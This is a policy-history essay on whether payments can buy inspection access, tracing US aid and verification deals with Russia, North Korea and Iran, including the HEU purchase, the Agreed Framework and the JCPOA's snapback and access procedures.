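Neither the purchase nor the advance gave Americans access to the dismantling of the warheads. Both countries keep the shapes of their weapons parts secret. In 1998 the US energy secretary asked for more access to the dismantling, but Russian officials said the two countries would have to negotiate this as part of another arms control agreement.

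Domestic politics in the United States nearly ended the deal. A 1996 law privatising USEC restricted sales of the natural uranium that made up part of the fuel's value, and USEC could no longer pay Russia for that uranium. Russia suspended deliveries in August 1998, and the two governments settled the dispute in March 1999. Russia was able to insist on payment because the United States also depended on the deal, which supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations over its lifetime.

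Russia finished diluting the 500 tonnes in 2013. Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate that Russia earned up to $17 billion. The Energy Department spent about $44 million on monitoring and related work in the first five years, less than 5% of the nearly $940 million that USEC had paid for fuel by April 1999. But most of USEC's money bought fuel USEC could resell, so the $100 million advance is much better evidence of what a payment for access could achieve.

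### The plutonium store at Mayak

At the Mayak nuclear complex in the Urals, the Pentagon paid for a secure store for plutonium from dismantled warheads. Russian officials had said a lack of storage might slow dismantling, although American agencies could not confirm the shortage. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999) explains how the costs rose. In 1996 the Pentagon planned to pay about $275 million, half the cost of two buildings with room for 50,000 containers in total. Russia paid little of its share, and in 1998 it said it could not contribute significant funds. The Pentagon then agreed to pay up to $413 million for one building with room for 25,000. This tripled the planned American cost per container, from $5,500 to about $16,500.

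Washington wanted to confirm that the plutonium in the storage facility was weapons-grade, that it came from dismantled warheads and that Russia would not use it in new ones. In January 1996 Russia's atomic energy minister promised to let Americans confirm how Russia used the facility, but talks on the details did not begin until October 1997. By February 1999 the Pentagon had committed about $165 million, but the negotiators had only part of a draft agreement.

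The draft offered the United States considerable access to the store. Russia would promise not to remove plutonium, except in an emergency, without first agreeing on ways to assure Washington that the plutonium would not go back into weapons. Americans could inspect six times a year. Each year they could choose up to 120 storage shafts at random, about 4% of the total, and scan one container from each. The inspectors would have about an 87% chance of choosing at least one affected shaft if Russia had replaced everything in 50 of them, but only a 4% chance if it had tampered with just one.

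The negotiators could not agree on how to show that the plutonium came from warheads. Russia said it would reshape all the parts before sending them to Mayak, which would remove important evidence of their origin. The Pentagon asked to take measurements at the reshaping plant before this was done. Russian negotiators replied that the information was sensitive and that the United States was not paying for anything at that plant. The Pentagon then decided to offer help with preparing and packing the plutonium in return for the measurements. It estimated that this help would cost $223 million for 50 tonnes.

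In the 1998 budget, Congress blocked that year's funds for Mayak until the two governments had an agreement on transparency. But this was late to start bargaining, because construction was already under way and the United States wanted the plutonium in a secure building whether or not it could prove where the plutonium came from. When the storage facility began accepting material in July 2006, there was still no clear sign that the governments had resolved the dispute.

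The uranium purchase gave Washington a stronger position than it had at Mayak because Russia earned more money with each delivery. The purchase also looks more successful partly because the United States demanded less. Washington bought the uranium without seeing the warheads taken apart, while at Mayak it wanted firmer proof of the plutonium's origin. In both cases Russia kept the design of its weapons parts secret.

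### Complaints about spying and subsidies

Russian officials complained that the umbrella agreement was one-sided. It gave Americans extensive access to Russian facilities without giving Russians similar access to American ones. The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Sign New Anti-Proliferation Deal* (2013) reports that the Kremlin called the American approach "very aggressive and intrusive".

The suspicion of spying was understandable, because an American intelligence centre helped the programme track its equipment and assessed whether projects might strengthen the recipients' armed forces. GAO describes the intelligence agencies giving information to the programme and does not say that visitors collected intelligence for the agencies, but Russian security officers had little reason to rely on that distinction. The photographs at warhead sites were one way to address such fears.

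The Congressional Research Service answers the charge of one-sidedness by pointing out that Pentagon contracting rules required the recipient of equipment to let Americans check it. Russia was not paying for work at American weapons sites, so it had no equipment there to check. Some American analysts still thought Russia could reasonably ask for a more balanced agreement once its finances had improved.

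Some members of Congress had the opposite worry, that aid for destroying old missiles would free Russian money for new ones. The US Code (2004) made aid depend on the president certifying that Russia was committed to spending substantial sums of its own on destroying weapons and would not modernise its forces beyond legitimate defence needs.

William Perry, a former defence secretary, called the programme "defense by other means" because it eliminated weapons that had threatened the United States. This is a good argument for paying, but it does not fully answer the complaint about subsidies. GAO found that Russia used at least 95% of the aid as intended, but Russia could have used American cranes as intended and still spent the money it saved on new missiles. How much it saved depends on what it would have done without the aid, and it saved little if it would have left old weapons to decay.

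The Pentagon also spent almost $200 million on two failed projects in Russia, including a rocket fuel disposal plant that nobody ever used, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005).

Washington found it hard to keep withholding funds. Arms Control Today reported that congressional conditions held up money from the 2000, 2001 and 2002 budgets for a plant to destroy chemical weapons. In April 2002 President George W. Bush said he could not certify that Russia was complying with its chemical and biological weapons agreements. *Bush Refuses to Certify Russian Chem-Bio Compliance* (Bleek, 2002) describes the resulting delays. The following January Bush waived the conditions and released $466 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Releases Money to Destroy Russian Arms*. Lugar defended the spending by saying that Russian stockpiles were the most likely source of weapons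 for terrorists. That danger was also a reason for Moscow to doubt that Washington would withhold the money for long.

### Why Russia let the agreement lapse

The two governments extended the umbrella agreement in 1999 and 2006. In 2012 the United States proposed another extension on almost the same terms, and in October a Russian deputy foreign minister said that Moscow did not want one.

Collina gives several reasons. Russian media said that Moscow no longer needed the money and did not want to risk revealing sensitive information, while Western experts thought Russian officials felt humiliated by depending on Washington to secure their own weapons. Russia also objected to the liability rules, which protected the US government and its contractors from almost all claims over accidents. That dispute had nearly prevented the 2006 renewal.

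The change in Russia's finances probably mattered most. Visits to weapons sites had always exposed secrets, but the payments no longer made up for that. In *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back*, Paul Walker, a former congressional staff member, said Russia had doubtless decided the "meager funds" were not worth the intrusion. Liability was easier to settle. The replacement agreement of June 2013 gave the two governments 90 days to resolve a claim, after which Russia could go to court.

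Under the new agreement, the US Energy Department and Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, kept working together to secure nuclear material. The Russian defence ministry did not take part, and American help with destroying missiles and chemical weapons ended. Oak Ridge Today reported that American monitoring of the uranium purchase ended that October because Russia had completed the work.

Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014, and late that year it told the United States that it would no longer accept help securing its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. GAO reported in 2020 that American staff had lost access to the sites holding this material and that outsiders knew little about their current security. Mutual inspections under New START continued until March 2020, more than five years after the paid access ended.

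### How much the money explains

The October 1996 agreement is the clearest sign that money could buy access. The same ministry agreed to stronger monitoring in return for a specific payment and carried out most of the measures within 16 months. In other cases, the effect of the money is harder to separate from the circumstances in which Russia accepted it.

Both governments feared that criminals or terrorists would steal nuclear material. This gave Russian officials a reason to let Americans in even without a large payment, and the Russian Navy's request for help suggests that some of them wanted the security equipment itself. A similar fear could give even a rich rival a reason to cooperate.

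Much of the money also helped Russia carry out cuts it had already accepted. START required it to reduce its long-range missiles and bombers, and from 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention required it to destroy its chemical weapons. Russia was already admitting START inspectors to its missile bases, so letting Americans watch it destroy those missiles probably exposed little more. A payment to a rich rival that had not yet accepted any limits would have to persuade it to accept both the limits and the inspections.

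A rich rival would not need the money as Russia did. In 1999, a year after a financial crisis, the uranium purchase provided almost 3% of the Russian federal government's revenue. For a government that collects $1 trillion a year, the same share would be almost $30 billion a year. Even when Russia was poor, it kept Americans out of most of its nuclear weapons complex, and a rich government could refuse access to less sensitive sites as well. It would also have little use for the fuel and food that North Korea accepted. The payment might have to be something it could not easily buy, such as advanced AI technology.

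## North Korea: fuel, reactors and food in return for inspections

North Korea was much poorer than Russia, and it had promised to admit inspectors before anyone offered it anything in return. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, which obliged it to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all its nuclear material. In 1993 it refused to let inspectors visit two sites. The following year the United States offered it oil and two power reactors, and agreed that the visits could wait until construction of the reactors was well advanced.

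### Plutonium that did not match its waste

North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon and a reprocessing plant, which separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. In May 1992 it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and said that it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990. The *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes how inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from that operation. The plutonium and waste did not match each other, and neither fitted North Korea's account of the fuel's history. The agency concluded that North Korea might have more plutonium than it had declared, but could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

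More waste samples might have settled the question. In September 1992 North Korea briefly showed IAEA officials the visible part of a one-storey building, and the agency later learned that the building also had a basement. North Korea would not let inspectors return to take samples there or visit another suspected waste site nearby. It said that both places were military and that the agency was using information from a third party. The IAEA replied that military sites were not exempt, and offered to discuss ways of protecting secrets as long as inspectors could still take samples. North Korea turned down this offer of managed access.

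On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, asked for a special inspection, which goes beyond the sites and information open to routine inspectors. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It suspended the withdrawal that June, but a year later it was unloading the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that Blix warned this evidence would be gone within days.

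### The Agreed Framework as a timetable

American and North Korean envoys signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. The table lists its terms, taken from the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), and those of the December 1995 reactor contract, taken from USIA's *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995). The United States, South Korea and Japan set up KEDO to deliver the oil and build the reactors.

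| Stage | What North Korea would do | What it would receive | What it would still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a month of signing | Freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring | Oil within three months, rising to 500,000 tons a year | Intact plants, spent fuel, the secret of its past production |
| Reactor contract signed | Readmit routine inspectors to its other declared sites | Construction of two power reactors | The same |
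| "Significant portion" of the reactor project complete | Accept whatever inspections the IAEA needs to check the 1992 declaration | Key nuclear parts for the first reactor | Intact plants, spent fuel |
| Key parts begin to arrive | Send its spent fuel abroad | A finished first reactor, when the oil would stop | Intact plants |
| First reactor finished | Begin dismantling the old plants | A finished second reactor | Plants not yet dismantled |
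| Second reactor finished | Finish dismantling | Nothing further under the reactor contract | None of these |

By the end of 1995, North Korea had received some oil and a signed contract, and the United States had inspectors watching the frozen plants. Neither side had risked much, because each could reverse its concession if the other broke the deal, North Korea by restarting its plants and the United States by stopping the oil.

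The third stage was riskier for both sides. North Korea would have to reveal its nuclear past before it had a working reactor, and it could not take the information back. Its partners would already have paid for years of construction. But they would still hold most of what North Korea wanted, because a power station produces no electricity without its nuclear parts. The payer in the instalment example is in a similar position after saving the largest payment for the end.

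American officials defended the delay in a 1996 text that the Federation of American Scientists published online (FAS 1996). They argued that the reactor project could not continue past that point unless North Korea accepted any special inspections the IAEA asked for.

North Korea was to repay the cost of the reactors without interest over 20 years, including three years with no payments. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* put that cost at $4.6 billion. At a market interest rate of 5%, these terms would make about two-fifths of the cost a gift, assuming North Korea repaid everything.

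Because inspections were tied to construction, every delay in building the reactors also delayed the inspections and meant KEDO had to supply oil for another year.

### Food and a visit to Kumchang-ri

In August 1998, the press reported that American intelligence suspected North Korea of building an underground nuclear plant at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni). The Agreed Framework banned new reactors of the Yongbyon type but gave the United States no right to search for them. Washington warned that the agreement was in danger unless Americans could see the site. North Korea said the site had a national security purpose but was not nuclear.

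North Korean negotiators first asked for $300 million in return for an inspection of a suspect site. They later reportedly wanted a million tons of food, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*. On 16 March 1999, after four rounds of talks, North Korea agreed to an American visit in May and further visits later. In the same statement, the United States said it had decided to "take a step" to improve relations, through a project to help North Korean farmers grow potatoes.

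Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that Washington had not agreed to any "compensation" for access (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US-North Korea Agreement on Suspect Site*, 1999). Her spokesman, James Rubin, said that food aid depended only on need. Representative Benjamin Gilman, who chaired the House committee on foreign relations, told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that the agreement "smacks of a 'food-for-access' deal" and would encourage North Korea to extort more.

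The denial is hard to believe. During the talks, Arms Control Today reported that unnamed officials had already connected the food with the visit. In GAO's *U.S. Bilateral Food Assistance to North Korea Had Mixed Results* (2000), American officials say the North Koreans saw the food and potato project partly as something they had received for opening the site. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin, 2005), a study for Congress, flatly calls a pledge of over 500,000 tons of food in the year of the visit a quid pro quo. Washington announced 400,000 tons of it on 17 May, the day before the American team's trip began.

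It is less clear how much food the visit brought North Korea. By Manyin's figures, American food aid that year was worth about $320 a ton, so 500,000 tons were worth about $160 million, roughly half of North Korea's first demand. But the United States had also promised 500,000 tons in 1998, during a famine and before any agreement on access. By the Arms Control Association's count, the 1999 total was 600,000 tons. If Washington would have repeated the 1998 amount anyway, the visit brought North Korea only 100,000 tons more, worth about $32 million.

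Fourteen Americans spent 20 to 22 May at the site. They measured and filmed all the underground areas and crossed them several times, following their own plan. They found a large complex of tunnels, mostly bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, according to the State Department findings reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). According to FAS's *Kumchangni*, the US government judged the tunnels unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for reprocessing, though North Korea could have adapted them with major changes. A second team found them unchanged and empty in May 2000.

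Sceptics pointed out that satellite images had shown more vehicles and people at the site before the first visit. Rubin answered that construction had not reached the stage when nuclear equipment would arrive. His explanation fits the bare rock, although nine months passed between the press reports and the visit.

The visit kept Congress paying for the oil, which was what Washington most needed. It probably revealed few of North Korea's secrets, because the tunnels were empty. A government has more reason to trade away access to a site when there is nothing to find there, so Kumchang-ri is weak evidence that food could have secured access to the two waste sites.

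Aid agencies also wanted access, to check that North Koreans were getting the food. Manyin reports the criticism that using food in political deals left the agencies with little to bargain with. In the potato project's first season, farmers harvested about 3,000 tons instead of a possible 8,400 to 12,600, because of late planting, bad weather and the government's choice of land.

### Late deliveries and secret enrichment

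By 1999, KEDO had missed its oil deadline two years in a row. Congress had begun to attach conditions to the money, and oil became more expensive. The Congressional Research Service (2001) put the cost of the oil at $100–120 million for 2001 and cited this cost as one reason the Clinton administration considered replacing one of the reactors with a conventional power station.

The reactors were much further behind. The Agreed Framework set a target date of 2003, but KEDO's main construction contract took effect only in February 2000. Workers poured the foundations of the reactor buildings in August 2002, according to KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project*.

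In 2002 American officials said that the postponed inspections would take three or four years and should start soon to avoid holding up construction later. On this estimate, the key nuclear parts could not have arrived before 2005 or 2006 even if inspectors had started at once. According to NTI, a Washington research organisation, North Korea was reluctant to begin. President George W. Bush had put it in an "axis of evil" that January, and it worried that the United States would not finish the reactors. The agreement's wording supported North Korea on timing, since a foundation is hardly a "significant portion" of a power station, but the Americans were right that waiting would delay construction further.

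In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme for enriching uranium, another way to make material for bombs. North Korea later denied having one, but in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The freeze under the Agreed Framework covered only plutonium plants, but North Korea had also promised in that agreement to carry out its 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both countries gave up enrichment.

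KEDO suspended oil deliveries from December 2002. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of that month and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. According to Hecker's *An Update on North Korean Nuclear Developments*, a North Korean vice minister told him and other American visitors a year later that his government had decided the Agreed Framework was no longer in its interest because of what the United States did in November 2002. Washington regarded North Korea's enrichment programme as the breach, while North Korea blamed the suspension of the oil deliveries.

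At the time, North Korea had received eight years of oil and the beginnings of a power station. According to Manyin, the United States had contributed about $401 million to KEDO by the end of 2002. North Korea still had about 8,000 spent fuel rods and a reactor that it restarted within weeks. It also stood to lose most of a $4.6 billion project, which should have been a strong reason to comply. That incentive may have been much weaker because the reactors were so late that North Korean leaders doubted they would ever get them. KEDO suspended construction in December 2003 and ended the project in May 2006.

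### "Action for action" without a written protocol

China, Japan, Russia and South Korea joined the United States and North Korea in new talks from August 2003. In September 2005 the six governments adopted the principle of "action for action", under which each North Korean step would earn a matching reward. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, but in July 2007 it shut down its plants at Yongbyon and received 50,000 tons of oil.

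In October 2007 North Korea agreed to disable the plants and declare its nuclear programmes, in return for more energy aid and progress towards removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, concluded after a visit in 2008 that North Korea's leaders had decided to end plutonium production permanently if the other five governments kept their side of the deal. North Korea handed over more than 18,000 pages of records, blew up the reactor's cooling tower and declared about 37 kilograms of plutonium. An American report had estimated that it could have produced up to 50 kilograms, which exceeds the declared amount by about as much plutonium as two Nagasaki bombs contained.

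Inspectors could have checked the declaration with samples of the reactor's graphite and waste, since years of operation leave measurable traces in both. Verifying the declaration posed essentially the same difficulty as in 1992. In August 2008 Washington said it needed a strong verification regime before it would take North Korea off the terrorism list, according to Arms Control Today's *Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks*. North Korea began to undo some of the disablement.

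In October the two governments announced an agreement on verification, and the United States removed North Korea from the list. But part of the agreement was only verbal. Arms Control Today's *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling* reported that a North Korean statement of 13 November covered only the written part, which left open whether North Korea had agreed to sampling. The United States, Japan and South Korea went to Beijing in December to get a written commitment to sampling. After four days the American envoy, Christopher Hill, said that North Korea was not ready to accept a protocol with all the required standards. The Spokesman-Review's *Nuke talks with N. Korea hit roadblock* reported that American officials now admitted that most of the terms announced in October were verbal understandings between Hill and the North Koreans.

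North Korea argued that verification belonged to a third phase still to come, and the earlier agreements did not require a verification protocol, as Arms Control Today noted. *The Lost Year* (Lanfried, 2010) adds that hard-liners in the Bush administration were demanding stricter inspections, which North Korea called "coercive". North Korea may also have hoped for better terms from Barack Obama, who was about to take office.

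Still, Washington had given up its reward for a protocol before it had the protocol. It could not grant the delisting in stages, as it could oil shipments. The 1994 agreement, by contrast, had specified the postponed inspections and the reactor parts that North Korea would not get without them. The six-party talks never resumed. In April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors again, and the next month it tested a second weapon.

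### Did phasing buy time or reward defiance?

Supporters of the Agreed Framework can point to a freeze that lasted eight years with inspectors on site. The small reactor can make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, so running steadily it could have produced about 48 kilograms in that time, more than the total North Korea declared in 2008. The freeze also kept the 8,000 spent fuel rods out of the reprocessing plant and stopped work on two larger reactors. North Korea had been willing to leave the NPT rather than open two waste sites, so insisting on special inspections in 1994 would probably have prevented the freeze.

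Critics reply that the threat grew anyway. The North Korea Advisory Group (1999), made up of members of the House of Representatives, found that North Korea had become more dangerous since 1994, partly because of its missiles, which the Agreed Framework did not limit. The enrichment programme is stronger evidence for the critics, because North Korea apparently pursued a second route to the bomb while accepting concessions for closing the first. However, earlier access to the waste sites would not necessarily have revealed the programme, since samples from them would have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made in the past. The monitoring covered too few places, and a different order of steps would not have changed that.

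The objection that payment rewards defiance also has some support. The United States promised North Korea two reactors on easy terms after North Korea had broken an inspection agreement that most other NPT members kept without payment. North Korea never got the reactors, but it did get years of oil, and more food after it demanded payment for access to Kumchang-ri. The 2007 oil followed a nuclear test, but it is weaker evidence for the objection because Washington had already proposed in June 2004 that Japan and South Korea supply oil during a new freeze. North Korea had called that proposal a "sham".

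Cutting aid did not bring inspectors back either. American aid fell from $173 million in 2002 to $29 million in 2003, and over the next few years North Korea separated more plutonium and tested its first bomb. China and South Korea kept sending food and other aid, so this was not a full test of withholding aid. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (2014) found that the United States had provided virtually no aid since early 2009, a period in which North Korea admitted no IAEA inspectors.

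Leaving the question of past plutonium production until last made more sense in 1994 than in 2008. In 1994 the plutonium in question was perhaps enough for a bomb or two, and the freeze kept North Korea from producing much more. By 2008 North Korea had tested a weapon, and nobody could judge how many more it might be hiding without knowing how much plutonium it had made. The IAEA never took samples from the two waste sites it had asked to see in 1993.

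## The Iran nuclear deal: sanctions relief in return for inspections

The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China reached a first nuclear agreement with Iran in November 2013, when talks with North Korea had been stalled for almost five years. Iran belongs to the NPT and says its programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

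Iran wanted relief from United Nations, European and American sanctions, which had cut its oil sales and shut it out of much of the world's banking system. Sanctions relief is an unusual side payment because it costs the government granting it almost nothing. US administrations had to ask Congress every year for money to supply North Korea with oil, but a president could suspend many of the American sanctions on Iran with a signature, and a later president could restore them just as easily.

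### A six-month trade in 2013

Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235. Enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to make it weapons-grade, so Iran's stock enriched to that level caused the most concern.

In the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), Iran promised not to enrich uranium above 5% for six months. It would keep half of its uranium already enriched to 20% as an oxide for reactor fuel and dilute the rest. It would also install no more centrifuges and let inspectors into its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow every day. The IAEA gained managed access to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges. According to Arms Control Today, it had never had this access before.

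In return, the six powers suspended sanctions on Iran's petrochemicals, precious metals and car industry. The broadcaster RFE/RL put the value of the relief at $6–7 billion. This included $4.2 billion of Iran's own money that sanctions had blocked abroad, which Iran would receive in instalments. The first instalment, $550 million, depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran was keeping its promises. If Iran had cheated after receiving it, it would have lost the remaining $3.65 billion, or 87% of the $4.2 billion.

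Both sides could easily reverse what they had done. Natanz still had 15,420 centrifuges of the oldest type, about 9,200 of them running, while the main oil and banking sanctions stayed in force. The governments renewed the arrangement until they had a full agreement. Unlike the 1994 deal with North Korea, this one added inspections at the start.

### What each side gave, and when

The governments concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Vienna on 14 July 2015. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed it six days later and includes its full text. The deal defined the days on which the two sides would act.

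| Date | Iran | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | Begins preparing its nuclear cuts | The EU and the United States prepare the legal orders for relief |
| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | Has completed the main cuts, confirmed by the IAEA, and accepts wider inspections | The UN and EU end most nuclear-related sanctions, and the United States stops applying its own to foreign companies |
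| Transition Day, October 2023 at the latest | Seeks parliament's approval for the wider inspection rights | The EU ends more sanctions, and the US administration asks Congress to repeal others |
| Termination Day, 18 October 2025 | Remaining limits continue | The UN resolution expires, and with it the threat of restored UN sanctions |

By Implementation Day, Iran had to reduce the centrifuges at Natanz to 5,060, a third of the earlier number, and stop enriching uranium at Fordow. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas, enriched to at most 3.67%. It also had to remove the core vessel from its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for weapons, and fill the vessel's openings with concrete.

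The wider inspection rights came mainly from the Additional Protocol, an agreement that many NPT members have with the IAEA. It lets inspectors visit places where a state has declared no nuclear material. The 2015 deal added electronic seals, instruments that measured enrichment continuously, and daily access to Natanz on request. Most of these measures had an expiry date.

| Measure | Years from January 2016 | Due to end |
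|---|---|---|
| Limit of 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz | 10 | 2026 |
| Limits of 300 kilograms and 3.67% | 15 | 2031 |
| Ban on enriching uranium at Fordow | 15 | 2031 |
| Deadlines for access to undeclared sites | 15 | 2031 |
| Monitoring of key centrifuge parts | 20 | 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 | 2041 |

The two longest-lasting measures addressed the risk of a secret enrichment plant, which had undone the North Korean agreement. Such a plant needs centrifuges and uranium. If inspectors track every centrifuge rotor and every tonne of uranium ore concentrate, a country that wants to cheat has to build a second, hidden supply of each.

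### Twenty-four days to reach an undeclared site

Iran would not accept inspections anywhere at any time, and the other governments would not accept open-ended delay. They settled on a procedure with deadlines:

1. The IAEA tells Iran why it suspects a site and asks for an explanation. This stage has no deadline.
2. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the IAEA asks for access in writing and gives its reasons. The clock starts here.
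3. Iran and the IAEA have 14 days to agree on access or on another way of settling the matter.
4. If they fail, a Joint Commission has seven days to decide what Iran must do, by consensus or by five votes out of eight.
5. Iran has three more days to comply.

The limit was 24 days from the written request, and somewhat longer from the first suspicion. The commission's members were Iran, the six powers and the EU. The United States, the three European countries and the EU had exactly the five votes needed to overrule Iran, Russia and China, if they all voted together.

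Critics said that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up a military site. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 108 hours, less than a fifth of that time. If Iran still refused access on day 24, the other governments would have to go through the deal's disputes procedure, which could take another 35 days, and then wait 30 days for the Security Council. UN sanctions might not return until day 89.

Defenders replied that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at a workshop in Tehran for months and renovated the building, but the samples they eventually took still contained enriched uranium. In 2020 Iran refused access to two other sites for about seven months, and inspectors again found uranium particles. This argument is weaker for research that uses no nuclear material, such as computer modelling or tests of conventional explosives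 for a bomb, and a team could move such work in a few days.

The deal did not exempt military sites, though requests for access were not supposed to aim at interfering with military activities. The IAEA kept its rights under the Additional Protocol, which normally requires only 24 hours' notice, and it made its 2020 requests under the Protocol. Iran's seven-month refusal violated it. By then the United States had left the deal and Iran had little sanctions relief to lose, which probably mattered more than the time limits in the text.

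### How the snapback avoided a veto

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. If restoring sanctions on Iran had required a new resolution, Russia or China could have blocked it. If sanctions relief had required regular renewal, the United States could have ended it with a veto.

The deal lifted the sanctions but let any government in it trigger their return by notifying the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to *continue* the relief. Unless that resolution passed, the old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. Russia or China could veto the resolution, but vetoing it would bring the sanctions back. If no member proposed a resolution, the Council's president had to, so Iran's allies could not stall the process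 by refusing to hold a vote.

The deal's snapback clause allowed the United States, Britain or France to restore UN sanctions alone, since each could file a complaint and then veto continued sanctions relief. The clause was hard to use against a small violation because Iran had declared that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying with the deal.

The snapback also protected only one side. If the United States broke its promises, Iran could complain to the Council, but the Council would then vote on whether to continue Iran's own sanctions relief, and the United States could veto the continuation. Iran's only real remedy was to stop complying "in whole or in part".

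### Two years of compliance and partial relief

The IAEA confirmed the cuts on 16 January 2016, and its quarterly reports over the next two years found Iran within the main limits. In May 2018 Iran had roughly 120 kilograms of enriched uranium. Its stock of heavy water, a material used in some reactors, twice exceeded the agreed 130 tonnes by less than a tonne, and Iran then sent the surplus abroad.

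After sanctions were eased, Iran's crude oil exports roughly doubled, to more than two million barrels a day. The US Treasury had estimated that Iran would be able to use about $50 billion of the more than $100 billion it held abroad, because debts and other commitments tied up the rest. But most large Western banks still avoided doing business with Iran. American sanctions over terrorism and human rights remained in force, and banks had paid heavy fines for breaking sanctions in the past. Iran complained that it was getting much less than the deal had promised.

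Critics in Washington thought Iran had received too much too early, while its own obligations would run out. The first complaint is only partly right, because Iran had to make its main cuts to its nuclear program, and the IAEA had to confirm them, before the sanctions ended. Most of the relief also came over time, through oil exports that depended on the sanctions staying off, so the other governments always had something left to withhold. The exception was the money held abroad, which nobody could take back once Iran had spent it.

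The objection to the expiry dates is stronger. From 2026 Iran could have installed more centrifuges, and from 2031 it could have stockpiled enriched uranium without limit. The snapback would have expired in October 2025, more than five years before the stockpile limit. During those years the United States and the EU could still have restored their own sanctions, but Russia and China could again have vetoed UN sanctions.

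Defenders answered that Iran would never have accepted permanent limits, and that the deal gave the powers at least ten years to negotiate new ones. Nobody can know whether those negotiations would have succeeded, because the limits ended long before they were due to expire. By April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, although the 3.67% limit was supposed to last almost ten more years.

### The payer withdraws

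On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal and restore its sanctions. Iran was complying with it at the time, as the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) notes. Trump objected to the deal's expiry dates and wanted an agreement that also covered Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups.

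The 2015 agreement left President Trump room to restore US sanctions. The EU promised not to restore its sanctions, subject to the disputes procedure. The US administration made a similar promise, but only "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress". President Obama provided relief mainly through waivers and executive orders. The administration did not have to ask Congress to repeal the sanctions until Transition Day, which was up to eight years away, so until then US relief depended on whoever was president. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement with the stroke of a pen.

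A treaty, which some people think Obama should have sought, had little chance of winning two-thirds of the Senate and might not have lasted either. The United States later left both the INF and Open Skies treaties, which the Senate had approved. Approval by Congress would have made leaving the deal politically harder, but Iran would still have needed some protection of its own against a U.S. withdrawal. The other side would need similar protection for any concession that a president can make and cancel alone, such as easing export controls on AI chips.

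The other five powers and the EU stayed in the deal, but the United States was able to cancel most of the sanctions relief on its own, and the others could not replace it. The restored American sanctions threatened foreign companies with losing access to the US market and banking system if they traded with Iran, and most companies chose to keep that access. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to well under a million in 2019.

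### How Iran used access as leverage

Iran waited a year before it responded. From May 2019 it announced a new reduction in its compliance about every 60 days and said it would reverse each one if it received the promised economic benefits. That July it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment. In November it resumed enriching uranium at Fordow, and in January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any limit on the number of centrifuges.

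At first Iran left most of the monitoring in place, which made sense as a bargaining tactic. The IAEA could confirm each increase in the stockpile, which added to the pressure on other governments while showing them that Iran was not making a bomb. A secret build-up would have put no pressure on anyone and might have provoked an attack.

After the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law in December 2020 that also used inspections as leverage. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's extra monitoring. It let the IAEA's cameras keep running for three months but kept the recordings to trade later. It would hand them over if Washington lifted its sanctions and delete them otherwise. Iran and the IAEA extended the arrangement, but Washington kept its sanctions and the IAEA did not get the recordings.

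Iran further restricted monitoring in response to criticism. It removed 27 IAEA cameras in June 2022, after the agency's board censured it over uranium traces at undeclared sites. In September 2023 it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Routine inspections of its declared nuclear material continued.

Access was a poor bargaining asset in one respect, because it lost value while Iran withheld it. Once inspectors had lost count of Iran's centrifuge parts, they could not use restored cameras to determine how many Iran had made in the meantime. As the gap grew longer, a return to the old arrangements became worth less to the other side, and any new inspections would have to be more intrusive.

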